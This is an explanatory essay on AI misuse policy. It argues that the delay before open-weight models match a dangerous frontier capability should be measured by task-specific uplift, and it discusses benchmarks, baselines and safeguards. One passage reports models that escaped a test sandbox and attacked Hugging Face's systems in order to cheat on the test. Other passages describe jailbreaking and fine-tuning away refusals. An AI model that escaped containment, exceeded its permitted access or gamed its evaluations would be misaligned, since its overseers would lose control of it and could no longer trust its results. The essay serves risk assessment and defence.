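# Task-specific uplift as the measure of when a dangerous AI capability has spread

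## The delay between the most capable AI and the AI anyone can use

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Few organisations can afford the computing cluster needed to train one, and the companies that train these models mostly keep them on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds.

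New abilities usually appear in a frontier model first and in open-weight models some months later. When the ability is dangerous, such as finding security holes in other people's software, the delay lets defenders see what attackers will soon be able to do. Most people who track the delay measure how long an open-weight model takes to match a frontier model's earlier scores on general tests, but this may not be the right measure.

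### Why capabilities spread

A given level of performance gets cheaper to reach every year because training algorithms and chips improve. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. By 2022 the company Mosaic was advertising GPT-3-level performance at about one-tenth of that price. The paper also cites an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing than GPT-3 had used.

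Running a model also gets cheaper. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that the price per token (a word or part of a word) at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though not equally for every task. In August 2025 it found that a person at home with one top gaming graphics card, priced under $2,500, could run models that matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The lag in real use may be longer, since developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests.

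Developers who publish weights can also learn from stronger models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it further trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on outputs of its own much larger R1. The result scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a hard set of graduate-level science questions. A Qwen model of the same size had scored 47% four months earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026), many observers think Chinese laboratories owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of the laboratories dispute it.

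### Safeguards, and who has access

Developers use safeguards to stop models from helping with harm. They train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, monitor for suspicious use and ban accounts. All of these can work with a closed model because every request passes through the developer's servers. Safeguards can also be the main difference between two products. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and that Anthropic mainly restricts Mythos to organisations that pass a verification programme.

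Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model on other machines, where the developer's filters, monitoring and bans don't apply. Refusal training remains in the weights, but Bernardi and colleagues cite work in which small teams cheaply removed it. Some measures are harder to undo, such as "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge of a subject like virology from the model. A government could make safeguards compulsory, but developers in a more permissive country could still publish without them, and some developers already do. The French company Mistral has released weights without safeguards so that users can test and refine moderation themselves.

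A dangerous capability is accessible when it is in a *widely available model*, one that a malicious actor can use without effective safeguards and at an affordable cost. Someone who can log in to a closed model but gets a refusal every time does not have the capability, whatever the model could do without its safeguards. In practice, widely available models are mostly open-weight, but a closed model also qualifies if attackers find a reliable way around its safeguards (a "jailbreak") or if its weights leak, as Llama's did a week after Meta offered them to researchers on request.

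How soon a capability becomes affordable depends on who is paying. The models that Epoch AI identified as fitting on a gaming card have at most about 33 billion parameters, while Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, has about a trillion and needs far bigger hardware. A criminal group can rent that hardware by the hour, but a teenager with a gaming computer has to wait until a smaller model has the same ability.

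### The adaptation window

In April 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, asked how policy should respond in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who argued that advanced AI will make attacks on infrastructure or with engineered diseases much easier, that enough people would try, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions, so governments must keep misusable models away from such people indefinitely.

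Toner accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion. A policy aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models are at the time, only has to watch the few organisations with enormous computing clusters. A policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid, has to restrict more and more people as the cost of reaching that capability falls, and it works less and less well. She compares this to a world in which the uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking, until anyone with a big enough plot of land came under suspicion for the traces in the soil. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem because the attacker only needs a model good enough for the attack, not the best one in existence.

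Toner's alternative is to make use of the delay, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*. The *adaptation window* is the same idea, the time between when a dangerous capability first appears in a frontier model and when it appears in widely available models. Toner thinks developers can lengthen it by holding back open releases for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by getting better at forecasting which capabilities are coming, so that preparation can start before any model clearly has them. She thought preparation should already have started for models that help novices make known pathogens, and pointed to a document in which OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of giving such help.

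One objection is that the frontier is what matters, because defenders with the best model can beat attackers with an older one. She grants that this will sometimes work and counts it as one part of adaptation. Her own doubts, which concern time, seem to me more troubling than this objection.

The necessary changes may take longer than the buffer lasts, several threats may arrive at once, and someone may discover a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer without any new release. She also wrote that a job that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within only a couple of years. Four months later, Epoch AI reported a delay of six to twelve months, which suggests that even a couple of years is too long an estimate, if benchmark scores are a good guide.

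A year earlier, Bernardi and colleagues had described how society might use this delay. In their account, someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it harmfully, and the initial harm leads to wider impacts. Most AI safety policy targets the first two steps by changing what models can do or who gets them. *Adaptation* targets the later steps, and they define it as reducing the expected damage from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion.

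The paper's running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient) to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state. The company can help *avoid* the attack by making staff names and contact details harder to find, and the state can help by making punishment credible. If the emails arrive anyway, the company can *defend* itself with staff training, warnings on suspect messages and tight limits on who may open sensitive files. If the thief still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones can provide a *remedy* by making the stolen files less useful to the buyer.

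*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay on the same framework for a more general audience, uses road safety as an example. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The example is encouraging about what adaptation can achieve but less so about how quickly, since cars had by then been on the roads for most of a century.

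Almost none of these measures works against more than one harm. Anti-phishing training does nothing against a pathogen, and screening DNA orders, which Toner lists as a biosecurity measure, does nothing to protect a power grid. Bernardi and colleagues therefore advise starting from one specific use, harm or impact and working out the other steps from there. A defender who follows that advice needs to know how long it will be before AI that enables that harm is widely available.

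### From a benchmark score to a number of months

Estimates of the delay are usually based on general ability rather than task-specific uplift. The best known use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI finds that a single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) stops being informative within about one to three years, because the leading models come to score near the top. The index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI describes a mid-2026 version that combines 41.

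The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, puts the capability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks on a single scale. In the current version each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The score to expect from a model on a benchmark is

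expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. To go from an expected 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together statistically from the table of known results, leaving out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

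Epoch AI compares the result to an IQ test, which is meant to measure broad ability and not any particular skill. It notes that a highly specialised model may score low while being very capable in its own field.

On a chart with one line for the best model of any kind at each date and another for the best open-weight model, the vertical distance between the lines is the gap in points and the horizontal distance is the gap in time. Epoch AI estimated that the gap averaged 7 points and 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, and reported the time gap as around three months. The 90% confidence interval for the time gap was 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the gap varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model in mid-2024.

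Epoch AI's update covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. On average, the open model was four months and 8 points behind. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to score higher than the older model, the average lag was six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in April 2026, shows why the choice of rule matters. It scored 151.6, above the 150.0 of GPT-5, released in August 2025, but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025. Judged by score alone, Kimi was a little over six months behind in late May. But the uncertainty interval around its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is wide enough for the first rule to treat it as level with some later models.

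Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has risen by 14 index points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a rise of 8 points takes nearly seven months, so by this rough check four months is at the short end of what the same data allow. Epoch AI adds that the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and leading companies do not always release their best models.

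The newest figure, from 3 December 2026, uses a different composite, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards because no better open model came out. A lag quoted at release is therefore the gap at its narrowest. Raschka makes no allowance for error in the scores, so his numbers are more comparable to the six-month figure for early 2026 than to the four-month one, and Kimi's three months look short next to six.

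Other evidence from late 2026 points the opposite way. Tom's Hardware cites Mozilla's September estimate of a three-to-six-month gap and suggests that limits on chips and distillation could stretch it to nine months, though that figure is a journalist's projection. Artificial Analysis rebuilt its separate Intelligence Index so that laboratories cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the added tests, which is consistent with the suspicion about public benchmarks but doesn't prove it.

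The lag also varies with the ability tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of four months for general ability in May 2026, roughly seven for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture in September, and six to seven for hacking in October. The dates and methods differ, so some of this variation may not reflect real differences between abilities.

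The claim is that each harm has its own adaptation window, which ends at *task parity*, when a widely available model helps an attacker with the relevant task as much as a specified frontier model did. *Headline parity*, when general benchmark scores match, may come months earlier or later.

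## What uplift on a task means

A model helps an attacker with a task if the attacker is more likely to succeed with it than without it. *Uplift* is the size of that difference. Take an actor A, a task T, a model M, and a baseline B, which is whatever A would use if M were not available. Then

uplift = P(A completes T with M) − P(A completes T with B)

where P is a probability and both probabilities assume the same budget of time and money. The budget has to be stated. Given ten years and a patient tutor, a great many people could learn to break into a computer network, and a model would add little to their chances. Given a weekend, hardly anyone could.

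In an invented example, the task is to break into a certain kind of company network within one month for less than $5,000. The baseline is internet search. The attacker may also have an open-weight model, or a frontier model with its safeguards removed or bypassed.

| Actor | Search only | With the open model | With the frontier model | Uplift from the open model | Uplift from the frontier model |
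|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% | 8% | 20% | 6 points | 18 points |
| Practitioner | 30% | 48% | 50% | 18 points | 20 points |
| Expert | 85% | 90% | 90% | 5 points | 5 points |

The open model has caught up with the frontier model for the expert, who gains 5 points from either. It has effectively caught up for the practitioner, if a gap of 2 points is small enough to ignore. It is far behind for the novice, who gains 6 points from it and 18 from the frontier model. The claim that open models now match the frontier at breaking into networks would therefore be right for the expert and the practitioner but wrong for the novice.

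### Ratios, time saved and quality

The comparison changes if the uplift in the same table is expressed as ratios. The frontier model makes the novice ten times as likely to succeed, and the open model makes the novice four times as likely. The practitioner's ratios are about 1.7 and 1.6. By ratio, the open model helps the novice far more than the practitioner, even though it raises the practitioner's chance of success by three times as many percentage points.

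Both are correct, but they serve different purposes. The difference in points gives the number of extra break-ins to expect per hundred attempts, which is usually what a defender wants to know. The ratio is unreliable when the baseline is close to zero. If the novice's true chance with search alone were 1% instead of 2%, the frontier model's ratio would double to twenty, while the difference would only move from 18 points to 19. An experiment with fifty novices would be very unlikely to distinguish 1% from 2%.

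Researchers often report uplift as an odds ratio, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. An odds ratio can't be converted into a gain in percentage points without the baseline success rate. A ratio of 4.7 would raise a 10% chance of success to 34%, or a 50% chance to 82%.

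Uplift can also be time saved. Suppose the expert in the table reaches an 85% chance of success after a month with search alone, but after a week with a model. At one month the uplift is only five points, but the expert has had three weeks free for other targets. On a graph of the chance of success against time, with one curve for work with the model and one for work without it, the formula gives the vertical distance between the curves at a chosen date, and the time saved is the horizontal distance.

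Some tasks have no natural pass mark. A fraudulent email is more or less convincing, so one can compare the average quality of emails written with and without the model, or compare both with the work of a skilled human. But a better email doesn't always improve the chance of completing the task. If one recipient in twenty clicks on the link, a criminal who writes to all 200 employees of a company is almost certain to get at least one click. A model that doubles the click rate doubles the quality of the emails but adds almost nothing to that chance.

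### The task

Writing an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, is only one step in breaking into a defended network. The attacker also has to find a way to reach the flawed software, run the exploit without setting off an alarm, move from the first machine to the ones that matter, and get the data out. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft of voluntary guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that harm to the public often comes at the end of a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them.

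A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a model raises someone's chance of writing a working exploit from 20% to 80%, and the chance of getting through all the other steps stays at 10%. The uplift on the exploit is 60 points. The chance of a successful break-in goes from 2% to 8%, an uplift of 6 points. (The ratio is four in both cases, which is one thing to be said for ratios.)

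Now take a model that helps a little with every step of a break-in but is not outstanding at any of them. If there are five steps and the model raises the chance of success at each from 50% to 70%, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3% to about 17%. That is a larger uplift than the brilliant exploit-writing model gave. Both calculations assume that the steps succeed or fail independently, which is too simple, since an attacker who gets stuck at one step will often find a way round it. Still, they show why a test of exploit-writing may overstate or understate how much a model helps with a break-in.

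Even within the task "write an exploit", difficulty and potential damage vary greatly. NIST contrasts common website flaws, such as those that let an attacker type database commands into a web form, with flaws in hardened systems such as operating systems and firewalls.

The number of attempts the attacker gets also matters. An attacker with a private copy of the target software can let a model keep trying after it fails, but one failure against a closely monitored machine may alert the defenders. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, and a better than 99% chance in a hundred. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, raises the practical problem of whether evaluators should report success within five attempts or within a hundred. The right choice depends on how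 much time and money the attacker has.

Testers can rarely use the real task. They can't have volunteers make a dangerous virus, so they use a *proxy task*, a safe task that needs similar skills. NIST gives the example of making a harmless biological agent with properties like those of a dangerous one. Hacking tests can be closer to the real task, such as trying to break into a real computer system with the owner's permission. When a proxy for the whole task is too expensive, testers use single steps instead. Failing a necessary step is good evidence that a model can't do the whole task, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the model can.

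### The actor

Most people who write about AI misuse distinguish between novices and experts, but they don't agree on who the novices are. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the published safety policies of twelve AI developers. For biological and similar weapons, OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. G42 describes a person with only introductory experience of biology. A model could plausibly help a biology graduate a lot and someone who has never worked in a lab not at all, so two companies could test the same model on "novices" and reach opposite conclusions.

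The descriptions of hackers are no more precise. Microsoft refers to low-skilled and low-to-medium-skilled actors without defining either, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia don't describe the attacker at all. Magic, a small AI company, gives the most specific description, of a malicious actor with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. An evaluator could build a test around that attacker. Zhang also points out that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published nothing of this kind, even though they can't withdraw a model after release.

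Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Money and time are the budget in the formula, and the other four belong to A. Separating the attributes is useful because skill doesn't transfer well between tasks. A virologist is an expert at growing viruses but probably a novice at hacking, so a person can only be called an expert at a particular task.

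In the invented table, the practitioner gains the most from both models, and the difference is especially clear with the open one. Uplift therefore doesn't fall steadily as skill rises. This pattern seems a realistic possibility. A practitioner can spot a bad suggestion, fix code that almost works and supply a missing step, while a novice has to accept what the model gives. The expert has little left to gain. If this is right, a somewhat weaker model will tend to catch up first for people who can correct its mistakes, and last for people who can't.

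Suppose a model can break into 60% of these networks by itself when someone gives it the target's name. The novice's chance rises from 2% to about 60%. The expert already gets into 85% of them, so any model could add at most 15 points, and this one adds nothing if it succeeds only on networks the expert would have got into anyway. An evaluator who tested it only with experts would record almost no uplift, even though the model had put the task within reach of nearly anyone.

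According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, apparently to get information that would help them cheat on the test. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so uplift as defined here doesn't cover this case. It measures the help a model gives to a person who wants the result.

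The novice may not get the full 60%, because someone has to set the model up, choose the target and notice when the model is wrong. The people who measure what a model can do alone are also usually good at *elicitation*, which means using prompts, tools, extra training and computing power to bring out a model's best performance. NIST advises evaluators to push a model as far as they can and to account for any difference between their resources and a likely attacker's.

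The expert may also gain much more than the formula shows if the task is too small. If the task is to break into fifty similar networks in a month instead of one, a lone expert has almost no chance by hand but a decent chance with a model that works unattended. NIST distinguishes three ways AI could increase cyberattacks, and all are forms of uplift on a suitably chosen task. *Accessibility* means a much wider range of people can carry out an attack, which is uplift for novices. *Attainment* means attackers succeed more often, for instance by using more sophisticated techniques. *Automation* means the same attackers carry out more attacks, which counts as uplift only if the task includes a quantity or a deadline.

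### The baseline, and the idea of marginal risk

In the table, the frontier model gives the novice an uplift of 18 points over internet search. But the novice could already download the open model. Over the open model, the frontier model adds 12 points for the novice, 2 for the practitioner and nothing for the expert. Uplift over search indicates how far AI has changed each attacker's situation, while uplift over the open model indicates how much worse things would get if the frontier model also became widely available.

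A hired expert is a much higher baseline. Suppose a criminal gang can pay someone who succeeds 85% of the time, while a novice member using the frontier model succeeds 20% of the time. The uplift is minus 65 points, so the gang would do better to hire the expert. The model is useful only to gangs that cannot find, afford or trust the expert, though there may be many of these. NIST infers from the grey-market price of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) that many attackers probably can't afford them. An attacker's budget therefore helps determine which baseline is realistic. An attacker with $5,000 may have nothing better than a search engine and free hacking tools, while a state already employs its own hackers.

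Using the latest open model as the baseline can hide gradual gains. If ten releases in a row each add three points over the one before, the total uplift is thirty points, even though no single release looked important. Determining whether an open model has caught up with a particular frontier model requires measuring both against the same baseline.

What to compare a model with was a central question in the debate over open-weight models in early 2024. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that most of the evidence offered for the dangers of open models did not address this question. They defined *marginal risk* as the additional risk to society from open models, relative to pre-existing technologies, closed models or another relevant reference point. For example, language models can give accurate information about pathogens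 that could cause a pandemic, but so can the internet, so a study showing only that a model gives this information has not shown that the model adds risk. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an earlier policy brief had already recommended comparing open models with closed models or with pre-existing technologies.

Kapoor and colleagues laid out six steps for an assessment. Analysts should identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, describe the existing risk without open models, describe the existing defences, present evidence of marginal risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state their uncertainties and assumptions. The team applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, from spear-phishing to biosecurity, and judged six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study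 isn't necessarily wrong, but it doesn't show on its own that open models have increased the risk.

The marginal risk framework can support either releasing a model or withholding it, though the conclusions Kapoor and colleagues reached in 2024 leaned somewhat toward release. If the comparison is with a closed model, for example, the analyst has to examine how well that model's safeguards work rather than assume that they do. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that the framework was not a complete basis for deciding whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh the benefits of openness against the risks and doesn't address risks that nobody has thought of yet.

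US agencies soon took up the idea. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended a marginal risk framework in its report on open models. SIIA (2024), a software industry trade association, cited that report in its comments on the first draft of NIST's guidelines, and complained that the draft treated the models too uniformly. NIST published the second draft in January 2025. The accompanying notice, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), lists a clearer emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes. The second draft applies only to the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces. It advises developers to consider the tools that attackers already have, including existing AI models, and to measure the new model's effect relative to those tools. For chemical and biological weapons, NIST adds that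 this effect varies by attacker. People who could already make a known pathogen in a professional laboratory gain less from a model than people who couldn't.

CSIS uses a gate and ladders to illustrate much the same idea, which it calls "distance to harm". The gate stands for a particular harmful outcome, and its height for how hard that outcome is to reach, regardless of how bad it would be. Each attacker has a ladder whose rungs are things like expertise, money, materials, staff and access. Every attacker starts with some rungs, which are the baseline, and AI can supply some of the missing ones. A state may be missing two rungs and a teenager twenty, so the same model can bring one attacker to the top of the gate and leave another far below it.

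Help from a model does not make a task feasible until the user has everything the task requires. A novice who lacks ten things and gets six of them from a model may show roughly zero uplift on the whole task, and a slightly better model that also supplies the other four may produce a large jump. An uplift of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that the next model's uplift will be small.

### From uplift to the risk of harm

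Uplift differs from what a model knows and from what it can do alone, though people often use either as a stand-in. A model may answer every question in a virology exam and still give no uplift, because the answers are online or because the hard part is the laboratory work. It may also fail every time it attempts a task alone and still be very useful to a practitioner who is stuck on one bug. NIST notes that many tasks don't divide neatly into a human part and an AI part. For those, the only directly meaningful test is an *uplift trial*, which measures how well people do the task with the model, preferably compared with similar people without it.

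Risk is a broader concept than uplift. NIST treats it as a combination of how likely a harm is and how large it would be, and stresses that misuse risk depends on what attackers want, what resources they have and how well society defends itself, as well as on the model.

How much a lack of materials limits uplift depends on how the task is worded. CSIS observes that a model may explain uranium enrichment without supplying any centrifuges. The missing centrifuges hold uplift at zero if the task is "enrich uranium". If the task is "explain how to enrich uranium", they don't affect uplift, though they greatly reduce the risk. A similar difference in tasks may explain why the study of virus protocols found a large effect on what people wrote, while a laboratory trial with mid-2025 models found no significant effect on what people completed. Either wording is acceptable, but a result for one should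 not be presented as a result for the other.

The same uplift can be much more dangerous in one field than in another because defences differ. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automatically finding security flaws, since hackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first. They judged the marginal risk to be considerable for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Open image models could be tuned to a particular person's likeness, people without special skills could then use the tuned models, and there was no obvious defence comparable to fixing a flaw first.

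Kapoor and colleagues' early 2024 judgement on hacking no longer describes the models accurately. CSIS, writing after the Hugging Face incident, considers that AI threats are materialising faster in cybersecurity than in biology or nuclear weapons. But Kapoor and colleagues listed the assumptions behind their judgement, so readers can now check each one. They assumed, among other things, that defenders would keep having better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

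Intent matters too, because the total harm depends on how many people of each kind try. If 1,000 novices, 100 practitioners and 10 experts from the invented table each attempt one break-in, about 59 succeed with search alone. The open model leads to about 79 more successes than search alone and the frontier model to about 201 more, so the open model produces roughly 40% of the frontier model's extra harm, taking every break-in to be equally bad. If 100 novices, 1,000 practitioners and 10 experts try instead, the open model adds about 187 successes and the frontier model about 219, so the share rises to roughly 85% even though every uplift figure in the table is the same.

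The number of people who try may depend on the model. NIST suggests that AI assistance could make a complicated attack look manageable to someone who would otherwise have given up on the idea, and could reduce the need for accomplices. An AI developer can in principle measure the chances in the table, but it has no good way to count how many people belong in each row. Police and intelligence agencies know more about that, so NIST proposes that the government help developers decide which attackers to plan for.

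## What it means for two models to give the same uplift

Uplift describes one attacker, one task and one model, so the length of the adaptation window depends on when each kind of model reaches a given amount of it. Fix the actor, the task, the budget and the baseline, and choose a level of uplift, L. Then

window for L = (date when a widely available model first gives L) − (date when a frontier model first gave L)

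If L is the uplift that a named frontier model gave, the window ends at *task parity* with that model.

Suppose that every six months testers measure how many percentage points the best model of each kind adds to a novice's chance of breaking into a company network, compared with internet search. The figures are invented.

| Month | Best frontier model | Best widely available model |
|---|---|---|
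| 0 | 10 points | 2 points |
| 6 | 18 points | 6 points |
| 12 | 30 points | 12 points |
| 18 | 40 points | 20 points |

The frontier model reached 18 points in month 6 and the widely available model passed 18 in month 18, so the window for that level is twelve months, the same as for 10 points. Over the same period, the gap between the columns grows from 8 points to 20. The delay can stay constant while open models fall further behind in points, because the frontier is rising faster than before.

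Tests every six months date these events only roughly. The frontier model may have passed 18 points at any time after month 0, and the open one at any time after month 12, so the true window could be anywhere from six to eighteen months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a more precise method. It finds the closed model whose results an open-weight model most nearly matches, then counts the months between their release dates. It describes this gap as time for defenders who can use the best closed systems to prepare.

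### Which level the open model has to reach

"Catching up" can mean that a widely available model matches an older frontier model, matches today's best frontier model, or crosses the level at which a harm becomes practical. By month 18 in the table, the open model has overtaken the frontier model of month 6 but is 20 points short of the current one. Neither comparison shows whether it has made break-ins practical for novices, because that depends on how much uplift they need. If 5 points are enough, the open model reached that threshold in month 6, when it was 12 points behind the frontier, but if novices need 25, it still hasn't reached it.

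A claim about how far open models lag, such as "open models trail by a year on this task", requires an open model that gives the same uplift as an older frontier model, which is what AISI looks for. A claim that restricting access to frontier models no longer achieves anything, or that defenders with the best model have lost their lead, requires an open model that matches today's frontier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) made this comparison and put the open-weight Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. A claim that criminals can now do something they couldn't do before requires only that a model reach the threshold, which one could test without looking at any frontier model.

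The adaptation window begins when a frontier model first makes the harm practical, so L should be the uplift at that moment, which is both a past level and a threshold. If the threshold is 10 points, the frontier crossed it in month 0 and the open model in month 12. A defender who waited for the open model to match the stronger frontier model of month 6 would conclude only in month 18 that the window had closed, six months too late.

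Comparing two models can sometimes replace testing one directly against a capability threshold. OpenAI's study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compared its open-weight model gpt-oss with o3, a closed model that the company had already placed below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, to create known threats. A model that does worse than o3 on the relevant tests is probably below High too. If gpt-oss had done better than o3, the comparison couldn't have shown whether it was below High, because nobody had measured how far below High o3 was.

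The current frontier is a poor substitute for a threshold because it moves. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Concordia AI and Z.AI, 2026) recommends the heaviest precautions for open releases that exceed the closed frontier, standard ones for releases that match it, and lighter ones for releases well below it. Under that rule, the month-12 model in the table would qualify for lighter precautions because it is 18 points behind, even if 10 points of uplift were enough to make the harm practical. The framework would have to catch that model through its other provisions, which are fixed "red lines" that suspend a release and advice that developers review whether small increases in risk have added up.

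### Safeguards on or off

The date of parity also depends on which version of the frontier model the testers use. Suppose a frontier model gives a novice 18 points of uplift with its safeguards off and 4 with them on, because the safeguarded version refuses most requests and the novice only sometimes gets round the refusals. An open model that gives 6 points is still far behind the version without safeguards, but it already helps the novice more than the safeguarded version does.

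The start of the window should be measured with the safeguards-off figure, because the developer and its chosen partners can begin to prepare once the developer has the capability. The safeguards-on figure matters for the end of the window. If attackers can get 17 of the 18 points by jailbreaking the closed model, the window has closed, whatever the open models can do.

Widely available models need testing with their safeguards off, since attackers can remove them. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on the science test GPQA held up. The released version had scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer.

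The team used a "helpful-only" o3, which does not refuse requests, as the closed model in the comparison. They treated it as an upper bound on what an attacker could get by jailbreaking o3 or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. This is the right comparison for measuring the window, but it favors release when used to decide whether to release a new model, because it assumes attackers already have everything o3 can do and so makes the new model appear to add less.

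Concordia AI and Z.AI would instead compare what a well-resourced actor could get from an open model with further training to what a closed model does as its provider runs it, with filters and monitoring. A developer needs this comparison to know what a release would add to the tools attackers already have. But it would date task parity too early, since an open model could beat a heavily guarded closed model on the day of release while being far less capable than the closed model is without its safeguards.

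Testing a closed model with and without its safeguards shows how much the safeguards hold back. Amazon did something close to this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The company tested a pre-release model on planning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, added safeguards where the results caused concern, and tested again.

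### How hard the testers try

Poor elicitation of the frontier model makes L too low, so parity seems to arrive early, while poor elicitation of the open model makes parity seem to arrive late.

Wallace and colleagues tried to do what a capable attacker would do with gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the ability to train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss on biology tasks with a web browser, and on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text, in a coding environment. They also asked the model the same biology question many times and took the most common answer, which did not help. They did not tune rival open models in the same way, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimate what those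 models could do. Part of any lead that gpt-oss showed may come from the extra tuning.

AISI gave every model the same limits: five attempts at each short hacking task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It did no special tuning, which it thinks led it to slightly underestimate the open models. The same number of tokens also costs more on some models than on others. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $85 could make about seventy runs with the cheaper model, which matters when a failed attempt has no other consequences.

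A sensible rule would be to measure the frontier model by the best performance its developer could get from it at the time, and the open model by the best the attacker in question can get from it now. This needs care because attackers can benefit from each other's skill. Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Anything a skilled group can build into the weights may therefore be available to a novice the next day, though skill at prompting spreads less easily.

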